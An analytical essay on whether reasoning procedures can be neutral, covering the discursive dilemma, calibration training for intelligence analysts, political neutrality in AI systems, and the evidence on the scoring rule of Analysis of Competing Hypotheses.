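|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A court's verdict can depend on what its judges vote on, even when every judge is consistent. Suppose the defendant is liable if P and Q are both true, and not otherwise. The court can find the defendant liable if it votes on P and Q separately, but not liable if the same judges vote directly on liability. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. The plan requires three reasons to hold, and each employee rejects a different one. Each reason therefore wins a majority, even though all three employees reject the plan.

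Having a group vote on the reasons for a conclusion, rather than on the conclusion itself, favours a predictable side. When a conclusion requires both P and Q, any majority for the conclusion is also a majority for P and for Q. Voting on the reasons can therefore change the result from no to yes, but never from yes to no. Someone suing for breach of contract, who must show both that there was a contract and that it was broken, should prefer this method before hearing any evidence. If either P or Q alone were enough, the method would favour the other side.

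List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't limited to majority rule. No rule can work for every possible combination of consistent views, count everyone's judgements equally, treat every question in the same way, and always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgements. A group can avoid the problem by deciding that some questions come first, but List and Pettit find "no independent mark of priority" to show which ones. It can also require a larger majority. With three questions like these, requiring more than two-thirds prevents contradictions, but three judges would then have to be unanimous. The judges in the table would reach no verdict on any question, and the defendant would presumably go free by default.

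A person reasoning alone can face a similar problem. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the link between ham and cancer is real and not a fluke, and a 0.7 probability that ham is the cause if the link is real. If they accept whatever is more likely than not, a checklist that takes the two steps in turn will lead them to conclude that ham causes cancer. But the probability of the whole claim is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, so they would reject it if they considered it all at once.

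Defenders can respond by comparing how often each order gives the right answer. Suppose each of the three judges is right about each question 80% of the time, independently. When the defendant is liable, voting on the reasons gives the right verdict in about 80% of cases and voting on the conclusion in about 70%. When only P or only Q is true, voting on the reasons wrongly finds the defendant liable in about 9% of cases, compared with 7% for voting on the conclusion. If the two kinds of case are about equally common, voting on the reasons produces fewer mistakes overall, and a court could reasonably choose it for that reason. But a court that considered wrongful findings of liability much worse than missed ones could just as reasonably choose to vote on the conclusion.

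### What counts as a good reason

People can also agree on every step of a procedure and disagree about what the steps mean. In a 1973 lecture, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed five features that scientists want in a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that scientists who share this list can still choose different theories. Copernicus's astronomy, which put the sun at the centre, was simpler than Ptolemy's in one sense, because it explained the broad pattern of the planets' movements with fewer circles, but calculating a planet's position was no simpler. It also conflicted with the physics of the time, so an astronomer who cared most about consistency had a good reason to prefer Ptolemy's.

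K-Dense's file leaves the same sort of gap because it lists considerations without weighting them. A designer could add fixed weights so that everyone who followed the file reached the same verdict, but the weights would then decide close cases. Defenders can fairly answer that close cases don't always stay close. Once Kepler had revised Copernicus's system, it was also much more accurate than Ptolemy's, which made the dispute about simplicity far less important.

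Fogelin argues that some disagreements never reach that point. He says argument works because people share many background beliefs and ways of settling disputes. Two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit can look it up in the record book. In a deep disagreement, the background commitments themselves clash. Opponents of racial quotas, for example, object that quotas help some individuals who were never harmed and burden others who did nothing wrong. Supporters reply that one group can have a claim against another. The two sides could agree on all the history and statistics and still disagree. Fogelin concludes that no rational procedure could resolve such a dispute.

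If Fogelin is right, a checklist for judging whether a policy is fair cannot be neutral about quotas, because its author has to count harms either to individuals or to groups, and that decision settles much of the argument. Richard Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, replies that people can resolve deep disagreements rationally, because both sides can suspend judgement without either convincing the other. Even if he is right, the outcome isn't neutral, since a university whose members have all suspended judgement will still either have quotas or not.

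Fogelin doesn't claim that deep disagreements are common, and the one about processed meat probably isn't deep. The cancer organisations and the NutriRECS panel both rely on medical studies, and a large, long trial would presumably influence both if anybody could run one. Fogelin's argument is a serious obstacle to neutral procedures for some moral questions, but it is little reason to give up on them in the dispute over processed meat.

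### A test of open-mindedness

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Maggie Toplak found an unintended slant in their own questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider other views and to take account of evidence against one's own. Stanovich and his colleagues had spent more than two decades developing it. The questionnaire measures whether people approve of a reasoning procedure, though it isn't one itself.

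Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, explain what made them suspect a problem with their questionnaire. In 1999 Stanovich's group had added nine items about changing one's beliefs. A typical item of this kind is "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence." Other researchers later made short versions in which such items formed half or more of the total, and reported correlations between openness and religiosity of −.58 to −.70. Stanovich's group had consistently found correlations of only −.25 to −.40 with longer versions, where these items made up between a quarter and a third of the total. (A correlation of −1 would mean that openness fell in a perfectly straight line as religiosity rose, and 0 that the two had no linear relationship.)

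Stanovich and Toplak thought the word "belief" might be responsible. A secular person who reads it may think of something trivial, such as preferring Pepsi to Coke, and readily agree that evidence should change it. A religious person is more likely to think of God, which makes it a different question and one where it is harder to agree. In their 2019 study, they confirmed by experiment that the word affected highly religious people differently and inflated the correlation.

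The clearest figures for the effect of rewording come from a separate project. *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2020) used a version of the scale with the word "beliefs" in its first study and "opinions" in the next two. According to Stanovich and Toplak, the correlation with religious belief was −.42 with "beliefs" and −.20 with "opinions". The share of variation that the two measures have in common, which is the square of the correlation, therefore fell from about 18% to 4%. Because the two wordings were used in different studies, differences between the participants may account for part of the drop.

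The psychologists unintentionally made the test harder for one group by choosing an ordinary word, which gives critics of neutrality a strong example. They were all secular, and Stanovich and Toplak admit that they would have noticed the problem sooner if the correlation had gone the other way. The College Fix's *Study finds need for intellectual diversity in psychological sciences* quotes a similar admission from the 2019 paper. Other researchers' startlingly large results prompted that paper, which came twenty years after the new items.

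The case supports the defenders almost as well. Stanovich and Toplak found the fault by comparing the items in different versions, tested their explanation, and recommended a new 13-item scale without the word "belief". The remaining items were just as strongly related to superstition and belief in conspiracy theories, which was evidence that the old items had added slant without adding accuracy. Stanovich and Toplak had earlier carried out a small swap test when they dropped an item about looking to religious authorities for moral guidance because no matching item covered secular authorities, such as a university's bioethicists.

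A smaller correlation isn't necessarily more accurate. "Opinion" may let religious people think of something trivial too. The new wording would then be fair to both groups but would hardly test how either treats its deepest convictions. Stanovich and Toplak suspect that many secular people would be less enthusiastic about revising a belief if the example were their vote against Donald Trump in 2020. Other measures can reverse the ranking. In a study that PsyPost reports, Christians were more likely to reject the idea that nobody should be absolutely certain of their beliefs, but atheists were less able to imagine arguments against their own position that they found somewhat convincing. To know how much of the remaining −.20 is bias, psychologists would need to know how the two groups respond to evidence, not only how they answer questions about it.

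## The case that neutrality depends on the errors already present

The psychologists David Mandel and Philip Tetlock hold that a corrective step is neither neutral nor biased until somebody uses it, because its effect depends on the errors that person was already making. They have used this view to criticise how intelligence agencies train their analysts. Defenders and critics of neutrality, by contrast, both look for a slant in the procedure itself.

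Their first complaint is that trainers treat each bias as if it ran in only one direction. Analysts hear a lot about overconfidence, where events they call 90% likely happen less than 90% of the time, but almost nothing about underconfidence, where such events happen more than 90% of the time. Mandel and Tetlock expect people warned only about overconfidence to become less sure of everything, which helps those who were too sure and harms those who weren't.

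They also complain that many structured analytic techniques consist of loosely defined steps. Each analyst has to decide what a step means, and these decisions add noise, or random differences between judgements of the same evidence.

Mandel and Tetlock offered both points as hypotheses. The first now has much better evidence than the second.

### Scoring a warning

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. If f is the forecast, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one forecast is (f − o)². Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. For events that happen a share p of the time, the expected score is:

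p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

Suppose two forecasters hear the same warning against overconfidence, and each responds by lowering a forecast by ten points.

| | Events happen | Forecast before | Score before | Forecast after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident forecaster | 90% of the time | 75% | 0.1125 | 65% | 0.1525 |
| Overconfident forecaster | 70% of the time | 90% | 0.2500 | 80% | 0.2200 |

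The warning makes the first forecaster's score worse and the second's better. The reason is clear when the expected score is written as p(1 − p) + (f − p)², where the first term is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove and the second is the squared gap between the forecast and the true frequency. Lowering a forecast by d changes the score by d² − 2d(f − p), which is an improvement only if the forecast was too high by more than half of d. A ten-point cut therefore helps only people who were more than five points too high, and it makes the score 0.01 worse for someone who was exactly right.

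### Cautious analysts and overconfident officials

Real forecasters err towards both overconfidence and underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts had made, mostly about the Middle East and Africa. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was an excellent 0.074. But their probabilities were too close to 50%, and differed from the true frequencies by about 12.7 percentage points. Making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90%, reduced this gap to 4.6 points. That figure somewhat overstates the improvement because Mandel and Barnes fitted the correction to the same forecasts they tested it on. They found underconfidence again in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2018), using 2,013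 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely".

Part of the explanation, as Mandel points out in Policy Options, is that it is difficult to be overconfident when you are right most of the time. But the analysts were even more underconfident about harder questions, which usually make people overconfident. Mandel and Barnes suspect that having to defend forecasts to sceptical managers and officials makes analysts habitually cautious. The finding shows that a warning about overconfidence would have been bad advice for these analysts, though not that such warnings had made them timid.

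That advice would have helped the people in a much larger study. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected more than 60,000 probability estimates from 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they called 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so they would have done better by answering 50% to everything.

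Friedman also had a random group of officials spend about two minutes before the survey reading a warning that earlier participants had been overconfident. They scored 0.274 on average, better than the 0.291 of officials who hadn't read it, and about nine-tenths of the improvement came from greater caution. This warning was as one-sided as those that Mandel and Tetlock criticise. It worked because the officials were overconfident. Even after reading it, they scored worse than someone who always says 50%.

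Friedman's officials were answering a quick survey, while the Canadian analysts were writing reports that their managers reviewed. The difference between the two groups may therefore come from the task as much as from the people.

### One course with opposite effects

Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial online course of three to four hours on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. They compared the analysts' judgements about city populations before and after the course. In one task, the analysts judged whether statements such as "New York had a larger population than Tokyo in 2020" were true and said how sure they were. In the other, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population.

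Before the course, the analysts' ranges were much too narrow, which is a form of overconfidence, but they were underconfident about the true-or-false statements. After it, they were better calibrated on the ranges and even more underconfident about the statements. Their average bias across both tasks fell from 21 percentage points to 1, but this overstates the improvement, because the remaining overconfidence on the ranges cancelled out the underconfidence about the statements.

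Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made people less confident, rather than teaching them when to be confident. Analysts who improved more on one task didn't tend to improve more on the other, which fits that explanation. But the study had no control group, and the harm was modest. The analysts' underconfidence about the statements clearly increased, but their overall error in confidence on that task did not increase significantly.

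The course materials may explain the result. Their tables describe two degrees of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence. In one exercise, the premortem, people assume that their estimate is wrong and explain why. This exercise resembles the "consider the opposite" instruction in many scaffolds, and it gives people who are already too cautious another reason for caution.

Agencies have an understandable reason for giving one-sided warnings. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, recall that American agencies took the blame for failing to predict the attacks of 11 September 2001, a missed threat, and then for failing to predict that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, a false alarm. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), they call this cycle of blame "accountability ping-pong". A warning that trainers write after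 one kind of failure can stay in the course long after analysts have begun to make the opposite mistake.

Developers who write scaffolds can make the same assumption. *The Central Thesis*, from a project that turns structured analytic techniques into prompts for language models, lists overconfidence but not underconfidence among the human biases the techniques should counter. To correct a particular model, a developer first needs to know which way it errs on the questions it will face.

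### Random error

Noise can reduce accuracy as much as bias can. If forecasts scatter randomly around their average, the expected Brier score rises by the square of their standard deviation. Suppose a technique removes a 10-point bias, which improves the score by 0.01, but adds scatter with a standard deviation of 12 points, which worsens it by 0.0144. The forecasts are now unbiased but less accurate overall.

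Mandel and Tetlock have some evidence that loosely defined steps produce noise. When analysts had to combine a grade for a source's reliability with one for the credibility of its information, they agreed much less if the two grades conflicted. This shows that analysts interpret such scales differently, but not that they would have agreed more without them. Experiments on analysis of competing hypotheses, including *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), have been discouraging, but the technique may have failed for reasons other than noise.

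Other research suggests that noise matters a great deal and that training can reduce it. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) set out a way to separate three sources of forecasting error. According to the blog Commoncog, most interventions in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, worked by reducing noise, not by reducing bias or helping people notice subtle signals. Mandel and Tetlock's second hypothesis is therefore plausible for vague procedures but shouldn't be extended to all procedures.

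A defender of structured techniques could accept all this. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that their main value is that they make reasoning transparent, and that they leave a record which reviewers can compare with events. An agency needs such records to find out which way its analysts err. But someone has to check them, and Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) noted in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that the techniques had received little systematic evaluation. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) proposed in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* bringing the techniques closer to forecasting methods, which could make them easier to score.

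### Political neutrality as a matter of degree

Events eventually show how accurate forecasters were, but most political opinions have no similar test. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI system cannot be completely neutral between political viewpoints but can approximate neutrality.

They give several reasons why complete neutrality is impossible. The ideal itself depends on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. The middle of the political spectrum is also a position, and declining to take a side helps whichever side is already stronger. No one can verify that a system is neutral, since its effects are uncertain and its designers' intentions are hidden. Developers also train models on text and ratings from people with political views, and a model that is balanced on average can still give slanted individual answers.

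These are good arguments against a perfectly neutral answer, but they are weaker against symmetrical treatment. A moderate answer is a political position, yet a model can still apply the same standard of evidence to claims from the left and the right. Fisher and colleagues leave room for this, because they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree. They propose eight approximations:

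| Applies to | Approximation | What it involves | A drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may not get information they need |
| One answer | Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering | Stating a fact can look like endorsing it |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Weak views can seem as credible as strong ones |
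| One answer | Output transparency | The model labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer can still influence people |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | The model responds consistently across users and political topics | Answers are less personal |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own leaning | Users' prejudices may grow stronger |
| One system | System transparency | Developers publish the system's known leanings | Users may be influenced anyway |
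| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among systems with different leanings | Contradictory answers may confuse people |

Some kinds of neutrality conflict. A model cannot both respond consistently to everyone and mirror each user's politics, so a developer has to decide which kind suits the purpose.

Fisher and colleagues' test of several models also shows that an instruction to "present all sides" can correct a slant on one question and create false balance on another. They wanted models to present several views on contested political questions, but to answer directly when asked about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3% of the political questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on 68.8% of the rights questions, which the researchers considered a mistake. These are old models, and GPT-4o classified all the answers,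 including its own. The researchers decided which questions called for several views, and they describe their choices as subjective.

### When there is no accepted answer

That subjectivity leads to the main objection to the third position. Mandel and Barnes could tell that their analysts were underconfident because they knew what had happened. In the dispute over racial quotas, people don't agree on the right answer, so nobody can tell what error people start with or what effect a correction would have. Anyone who wants to steer an audience can also use the position to excuse a one-sided instruction, by claiming that the audience already leaned the other way.

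One reply is to test people on similar questions that do have answers, but errors on factual questions are weak evidence about errors on political ones. Even on two tasks about city populations, Kelly and Mandel's analysts were overconfident on one and underconfident on the other.

A better reply is that some errors can be detected without knowing the answer. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The two average probabilities should add up to about 100%. Across 280 such questions they added up to 110%, and the total exceeded 100% for 244 of them. The officials were too ready to believe whichever statement they were shown.

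Researchers can look for similar inconsistencies in political answers, as AI companies do when they send models paired prompts from opposing sides. In *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations*, Han (2026) proposes examining how models explain each side's behaviour. A model can be polite to both sides while attributing one side's actions to circumstances and the other's to personal failings.

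These checks find only some errors. An official who gives Boko Haram 90% and ISIS 10% passes Friedman's test even if the truth is the reverse. A model that describes two political groups differently may also be accurate, because the groups may have behaved differently.

Tetlock and Mellers suggest having rival political camps agree on how to measure accuracy, so that neither can dismiss the results as partisan. This could work for predictions about a policy's effects, but not for disagreements about whether the policy is fair. For those, someone designing a procedure could at least avoid assuming which way people err, for example by asking them why their view might be too strong and why it might be too weak. Kelly and Mandel suggest that training that covers both kinds of error might work better, though they did not test this.

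## Analysis of competing hypotheses: what its scoring rule favours

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a one-sided correction of the kind Mandel and Tetlock criticise. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, designed it for people who settle on a favourite explanation early and then look for evidence that fits it. Users of ACH compare several explanations at once and rank them by the evidence against each.

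ACH steers verdicts only if it reliably shifts them towards one kind of hypothesis. Experiments could also show that it makes no difference to accuracy, or that it adds random error, so that the same person judges similar cases differently. So far there is much more evidence that ACH fails to help than that it steers verdicts.

### How ACH became standard training

Heuer described the technique in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book. He called it "a surprisingly effective, proven process" and recommended it for controversial issues, where analysts may want a record of what they considered.

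American agencies at first treated such techniques as optional. After the intelligence failures that preceded 11 September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 made structured techniques compulsory, and Britain and other Western countries introduced similar reforms. In 2009 the US government's manual for analysts said that ACH had proved highly effective with large amounts of data. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* points out that the manual cited no evidence for this.

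There was a little evidence in favour of ACH. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) mentions a 2000 paper in which Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal methods and found that it had a significant advantage. Most later results have been less encouraging.

ACH has eight steps, which Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, set out roughly as follows:

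1. List all the possible hypotheses, making sure that no two can both be true.
2. List the relevant evidence, including the absence of things that one would expect to see.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis.
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to distinguish between the hypotheses, and reconsider the list of hypotheses.
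5. Add up the inconsistent ratings for each hypothesis, and put the hypothesis with the lowest total first.
6. Check whether the ranking depends on a few items that might be wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the winner.
8. List future events that would support the conclusion or count against it.

Most of this is sensible advice for almost any investigation. The unusual part is step 5, where analysts ignore all the evidence in favour of a hypothesis.

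### Counting only the evidence against

Analysts rate each item from −2 (highly inconsistent with the hypothesis) to 2 (highly consistent), but only the negative ratings count towards the score. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* gives an example with five pieces of evidence:

| | Ratings | Sum of all ratings | ACH score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 2, 2, 2, 2, −2 | 6 | −2 |
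| Hypothesis B | 0, 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0 | −1 |

ACH ranks B first because there is less evidence against it. The fact that four pieces of evidence strongly fit A and only one weakly fits B does not affect the ranking.

Heuer had a good reason to distrust supporting evidence. Suppose investigators think an employee is selling secrets and discover that he is in debt. The debt fits their theory, but it fits equally well with the theory that he gambles. If they count every such discovery as support, a favourite theory can look very strong even though nothing they have found distinguishes it from its rivals.

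Another reason may be philosophical. Karl Popper argued that no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but a single black one disproves it. Mandel and his co-authors Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami suspect that ACH misapplies this argument. Popper was writing about universal claims, whereas analysts usually ask about particular cases, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and one piece of contrary evidence seldom settles those.

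The main problem with the scoring rule is that it favours hypotheses that predict little. Roberts tried his ACH program on the XZ backdoor. The hypothesis that some unknown person planted it for unknown reasons conflicts with almost no evidence, so its score will stay close to zero. A hypothesis that names a particular intelligence service makes predictions about the culprit's methods, targets and working hours. It loses points for each prediction that turns out wrong and gains none for those that turn out right.

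Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, a hypothesis gains support by making the evidence likely. Suppose that ratings of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 mean that an item of evidence has a probability of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 if the hypothesis is true, and that the five items are independent. The probability of seeing all five is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.066, if A is true, and 0.5³ × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 0.026, if B is true. The evidence therefore favours A by 2.5 to 1, even though ACH ranks B first.

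ACH would give the right answer in this example if the fifth item were almost impossible under A, with a probability below about 0.04 instead of 0.1. Heuer's rule is reasonable when conflicting evidence nearly refutes a hypothesis, but misleading when the evidence only makes the hypothesis less likely.

Step 4 also deals with much of Heuer's worry. If the employee's debts fit every hypothesis equally well, the analyst should have deleted them from the table before adding up the scores. The supporting evidence that remains helps to tell the hypotheses apart, and ignoring it corrects for the same problem twice, as reviewers do when they mark cohort studies down a second time for confounding.

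A swap test would not reveal ACH's bias towards the vaguer of two hypotheses. If A and B exchange names and ratings, they also exchange places in the ranking, so ACH treats them symmetrically.

Not everyone who teaches ACH uses this rule. Dhami and her colleagues note that analysts following a British Ministry of Defence manual score how likely each piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis, then add up the scores. Supporting evidence therefore raises a hypothesis's score, so an American and a British analyst could both believe they were using ACH and reach different conclusions from the same table.

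### Four tribes and twelve cues

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested ACH on a problem whose correct answer they could calculate. They recruited 50 British intelligence analysts on a training course, with 14 months' experience on average. Half, chosen at random, had ACH training before the test and followed the eight steps on paper. The other half solved the problem however they liked and had the training afterwards.

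The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (its base rate), which was 5% for the Acanda, 20% for the Bango, 30% for the Conda and 45% for the Dengo. They also knew how common twelve characteristics, or cues, were in each tribe, and which of these the man had. For example, he was under 40, like 90% of the Conda but only 10% of the Acanda. If the cues are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 0.08 for Acanda, 0.15 for Bango, 0.46 for Conda and 0.31 for Dengo.

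On average, the analysts' probabilities were 0.26 away from these answers with ACH and 0.21 away without it. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 14% of the time (p = .14), so the experiment doesn't establish that ACH made the analysts less accurate. But a large benefit is unlikely, since the 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement of 0.02 to a deterioration of 0.11.

The analysts ranked the hypotheses poorly whether or not they used ACH. The average correlation between their rankings and the correct order was .29 with ACH and .24 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. This weakens a possible defence of ACH, that it is meant to rank hypotheses, not to produce exact probabilities.

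ACH helped the analysts with one part of the task, judging how useful each cue was. The researchers compared the analysts' ratings of each cue with how much it actually improved the chance of picking the right tribe. The average correlation was .68 with ACH and .17 without it, which suggests that comparing each piece of evidence with every hypothesis is a good way to find out which evidence matters.

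Yet the analysts who used ACH and rated the cues well were hardly more accurate than those who used it and rated them badly, whereas in the other group the good raters were noticeably more accurate. The researchers suggest this is because ACH directs attention to one piece of evidence at a time and then provides only a crude rule for combining the results. They hadn't predicted this finding and say it should be replicated.

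Much of the analysts' error came from the unpacking effect, people's tendency to give a possibility more total probability when they judge its parts separately. The man had to belong to one of the four tribes, so their probabilities should have added up to 100%. They added up to 177% with ACH and 154% without it, though the difference between the groups could again be due to chance (p = .13). When the same analysts judged only whether the man was from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the totals were 95% and 98%. ACH has no step in which analysts check that their probabilities add up to 100%.

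Simple arithmetic achieved more than the training. If an analyst gave the four tribes probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2, the researchers subtracted 0.05 from each to make the total 1. This correction reduced the average error across both groups from 0.23 to 0.15 and almost eliminated the gap between the groups. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 0.09, 61% below the original. Averaging the answers of as few as three analysts produced most of the gain.

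These improvements are less impressive than they look. Someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 0.25 would have been only 0.135 away from the correct answers, closer than the typical analyst even after the correction. Averaging also reduced the error of random numbers, because it moves extreme answers towards the middle. But averaging the analysts' answers also brought their ranking of the tribes closer to the correct one, which didn't happen with random numbers, so the analysts' answers did contain some information about the tribes.

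### Leaving out the base rates

ACH has no instructions for using base rates. Dhami and colleagues studied the worksheets from the same experiment and found that 3 of the 25 analysts using ACH had taken the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 who didn't use it (p = .002).

The last column below shows what this omission could do. It applies Bayes' rule to the figures for the twelve cues as if the four tribes were equally large. This calculation is new and is not a result of the study.

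| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability | Probability without base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Bango | 20% | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Conda | 30% | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Dengo | 45% | 0.31 | 0.15 |

Someone who ignores the base rates will put the Acanda, the rarest tribe, first. The cues favour Acanda over Conda by only about 1.09 to 1, but there are six Conda for every Acanda. The Acanda and the Conda are the hostile tribes in the story, so ignoring the base rates also raises the estimated probability that the man is hostile, from 0.54 to 0.69.

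With other tribes, the same mistake could make a hostile man look friendly, but it always favours hypotheses that are rare to begin with. It therefore steers analysts towards overrating sabotage when a machine breaks down and spies when a document goes missing.

The experiment doesn't show that ACH had this effect on people's conclusions. Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH correctly chose the Conda, as did 8 of the 24 others who reached a conclusion. Neither article reports which tribes the rest chose, so we can't tell whether the analysts who ignored the base rates favoured the Acanda.

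A defender of ACH could also repair the procedure by adding the base rates to the table as a thirteenth piece of evidence. Suppose an analyst rates an observation −2 if its probability given a tribe is at most 10%, −1 if it is above 10% but at most 25%, and 0 otherwise. With the twelve cues alone, all four tribes score −7, so ACH can't separate them. Rating the tribes' sizes the same way puts Conda and Dengo joint first on −7, followed by Bango on −8 and Acanda on −9. Apart from the tie, this is the correct order.

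Whether the repair works depends on the analyst's threshold for "inconsistent". If the analyst gives −1 to everything that is more than 10% but less than 50% likely, Dengo comes last, with or without the extra row, although it is the second most likely tribe. ACH doesn't define "inconsistent", so both ways of rating are legitimate.

### Random error

Choices like this one can make judgements less consistent as well as less accurate. Dhami and her colleagues found that only one of the 25 analysts using ACH applied their rating rule the same way to all the evidence, compared with 4 of the 9 analysts in the other group whose rule the researchers could check. Nine of the 25 also reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own table, while all 16 analysts in the other group whose reasoning the researchers could follow were consistent.

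These comparisons are somewhat unfair to ACH. Analysts who devised their own method probably chose one they found easy to apply, and the researchers couldn't check those who left no clear method on paper.

The worksheets also show that most of the analysts disregarded Heuer's scoring rule. Only 5 of the 25 relied only on the evidence against each hypothesis, as they had been trained to do, and 19 combined the evidence for and against. That was probably wise, but it means the experiment provides little evidence about how the rule affects people who follow it.

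Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, ran a larger experiment with a swap test. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether people suspected of painting graffiti were gang members or street artists. The evidence in each case was a background check and statements from two informants, with a grade for each informant's reliability. The six cases formed three mirrored pairs, in which whatever pointed to a gang member in one case pointed to a street artist in the other.

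Someone who gives a probability of 0.7 to "gang member" in one case should give 0.7 to "street artist" in its mirror image. The participants' answers differed from this standard by an average of 0.22 with ACH and 0.18 without it. The difference is small and just short of statistical significance (p = .051), so it is only weak evidence that ACH adds random error. But it is much better evidence that ACH doesn't make judgements more consistent, and consistency is one of the main reasons for using a fixed procedure.

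The mirrored pairs also help to distinguish random error from steering. If people had leaned towards "gang member", this answer would have received higher probabilities than "street artist" did on equivalent evidence. Across all the participants, no average differed from its mirror image by more than 0.05. Individuals were inconsistent, but their inconsistencies mostly cancelled out. (These averages combine the people who used ACH with those who didn't, so they could hide opposite leanings in the two groups.)

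The researchers did find one bias among people using ACH. Before seeing the cases, participants had said how likely a claim was to be true if it came from an informant of a given reliability. A claim with a 50% chance of being true is not evidence for or against a suspect. Yet participants gave such claims about a third as much weight as claims they considered certain, always in favour of the hypothesis the informant had named. Similarly, Friedman's officials believed whichever statement they were shown. The other group in the ACH study didn't rate individual pieces of evidence, so ACH may not be the cause.

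Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment in which people using ACH treated two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent. Drawing attention to the overlap made this worse. Double counting can help or harm any hypothesis, but it always exaggerates evidence that several reports take from one original source.

Testing the main suspicion about Heuer's rule would require comparing a vague hypothesis with a precise one, and neither the graffiti cases nor the tribe problem did this. "Gang member" and "street artist" are about equally specific, and the analysts had percentages for the same twelve characteristics of every tribe.

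### The bias that ACH was meant to remove

ACH might still be worthwhile if it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Dhami and her co-authors describe an experiment by Lehner and colleagues with 24 people. ACH reduced the bias in people without analytic experience but not in experienced analysts, partly because the experienced analysts were less biased to begin with. The sample was tiny, but the result fits Mandel and Tetlock's view.

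Most analysts may not make the mistake that Heuer's rule is meant to correct, which is counting only the evidence that supports a hypothesis. In the tribe experiment, the researchers could identify the method used by 20 of the analysts without ACH training. Only 4 of them added up the supporting evidence alone, while the other 16 considered evidence on both sides. Because Heuer's rule counts only the evidence against each hypothesis, ACH could make such analysts less balanced. Most of the trained analysts avoided this by ignoring the rule.

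Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that the British government teaches its analysts. According to Karvetski and Mandel, it did not reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people received the evidence.

The layout of the table may be part of the problem. Product on Purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)*, a page from the library Thinking Framework Skills, describes a 2024 study by Dhami, Belton and others in which the standard layout, with hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows, did not reduce confirmation bias, but swapping the rows and columns did. That comparison involved 161 students and staff at a British university, who worked with ready-made tables instead of carrying out all eight steps. In a second part of the study, 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets judged similar problems, and about two-thirds weighed the evidence for and against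 each hypothesis without any training in ACH.

According to the same page, Otzipka (2025) found that ACH made people more confident in their judgements about guilt without making them more accurate or less biased. People can become more confident that a suspect is innocent as well as that a suspect is guilty, so this finding doesn't show a shift towards "guilty". The added confidence is still harmful if courts take an expert's confidence as a sign of accuracy.

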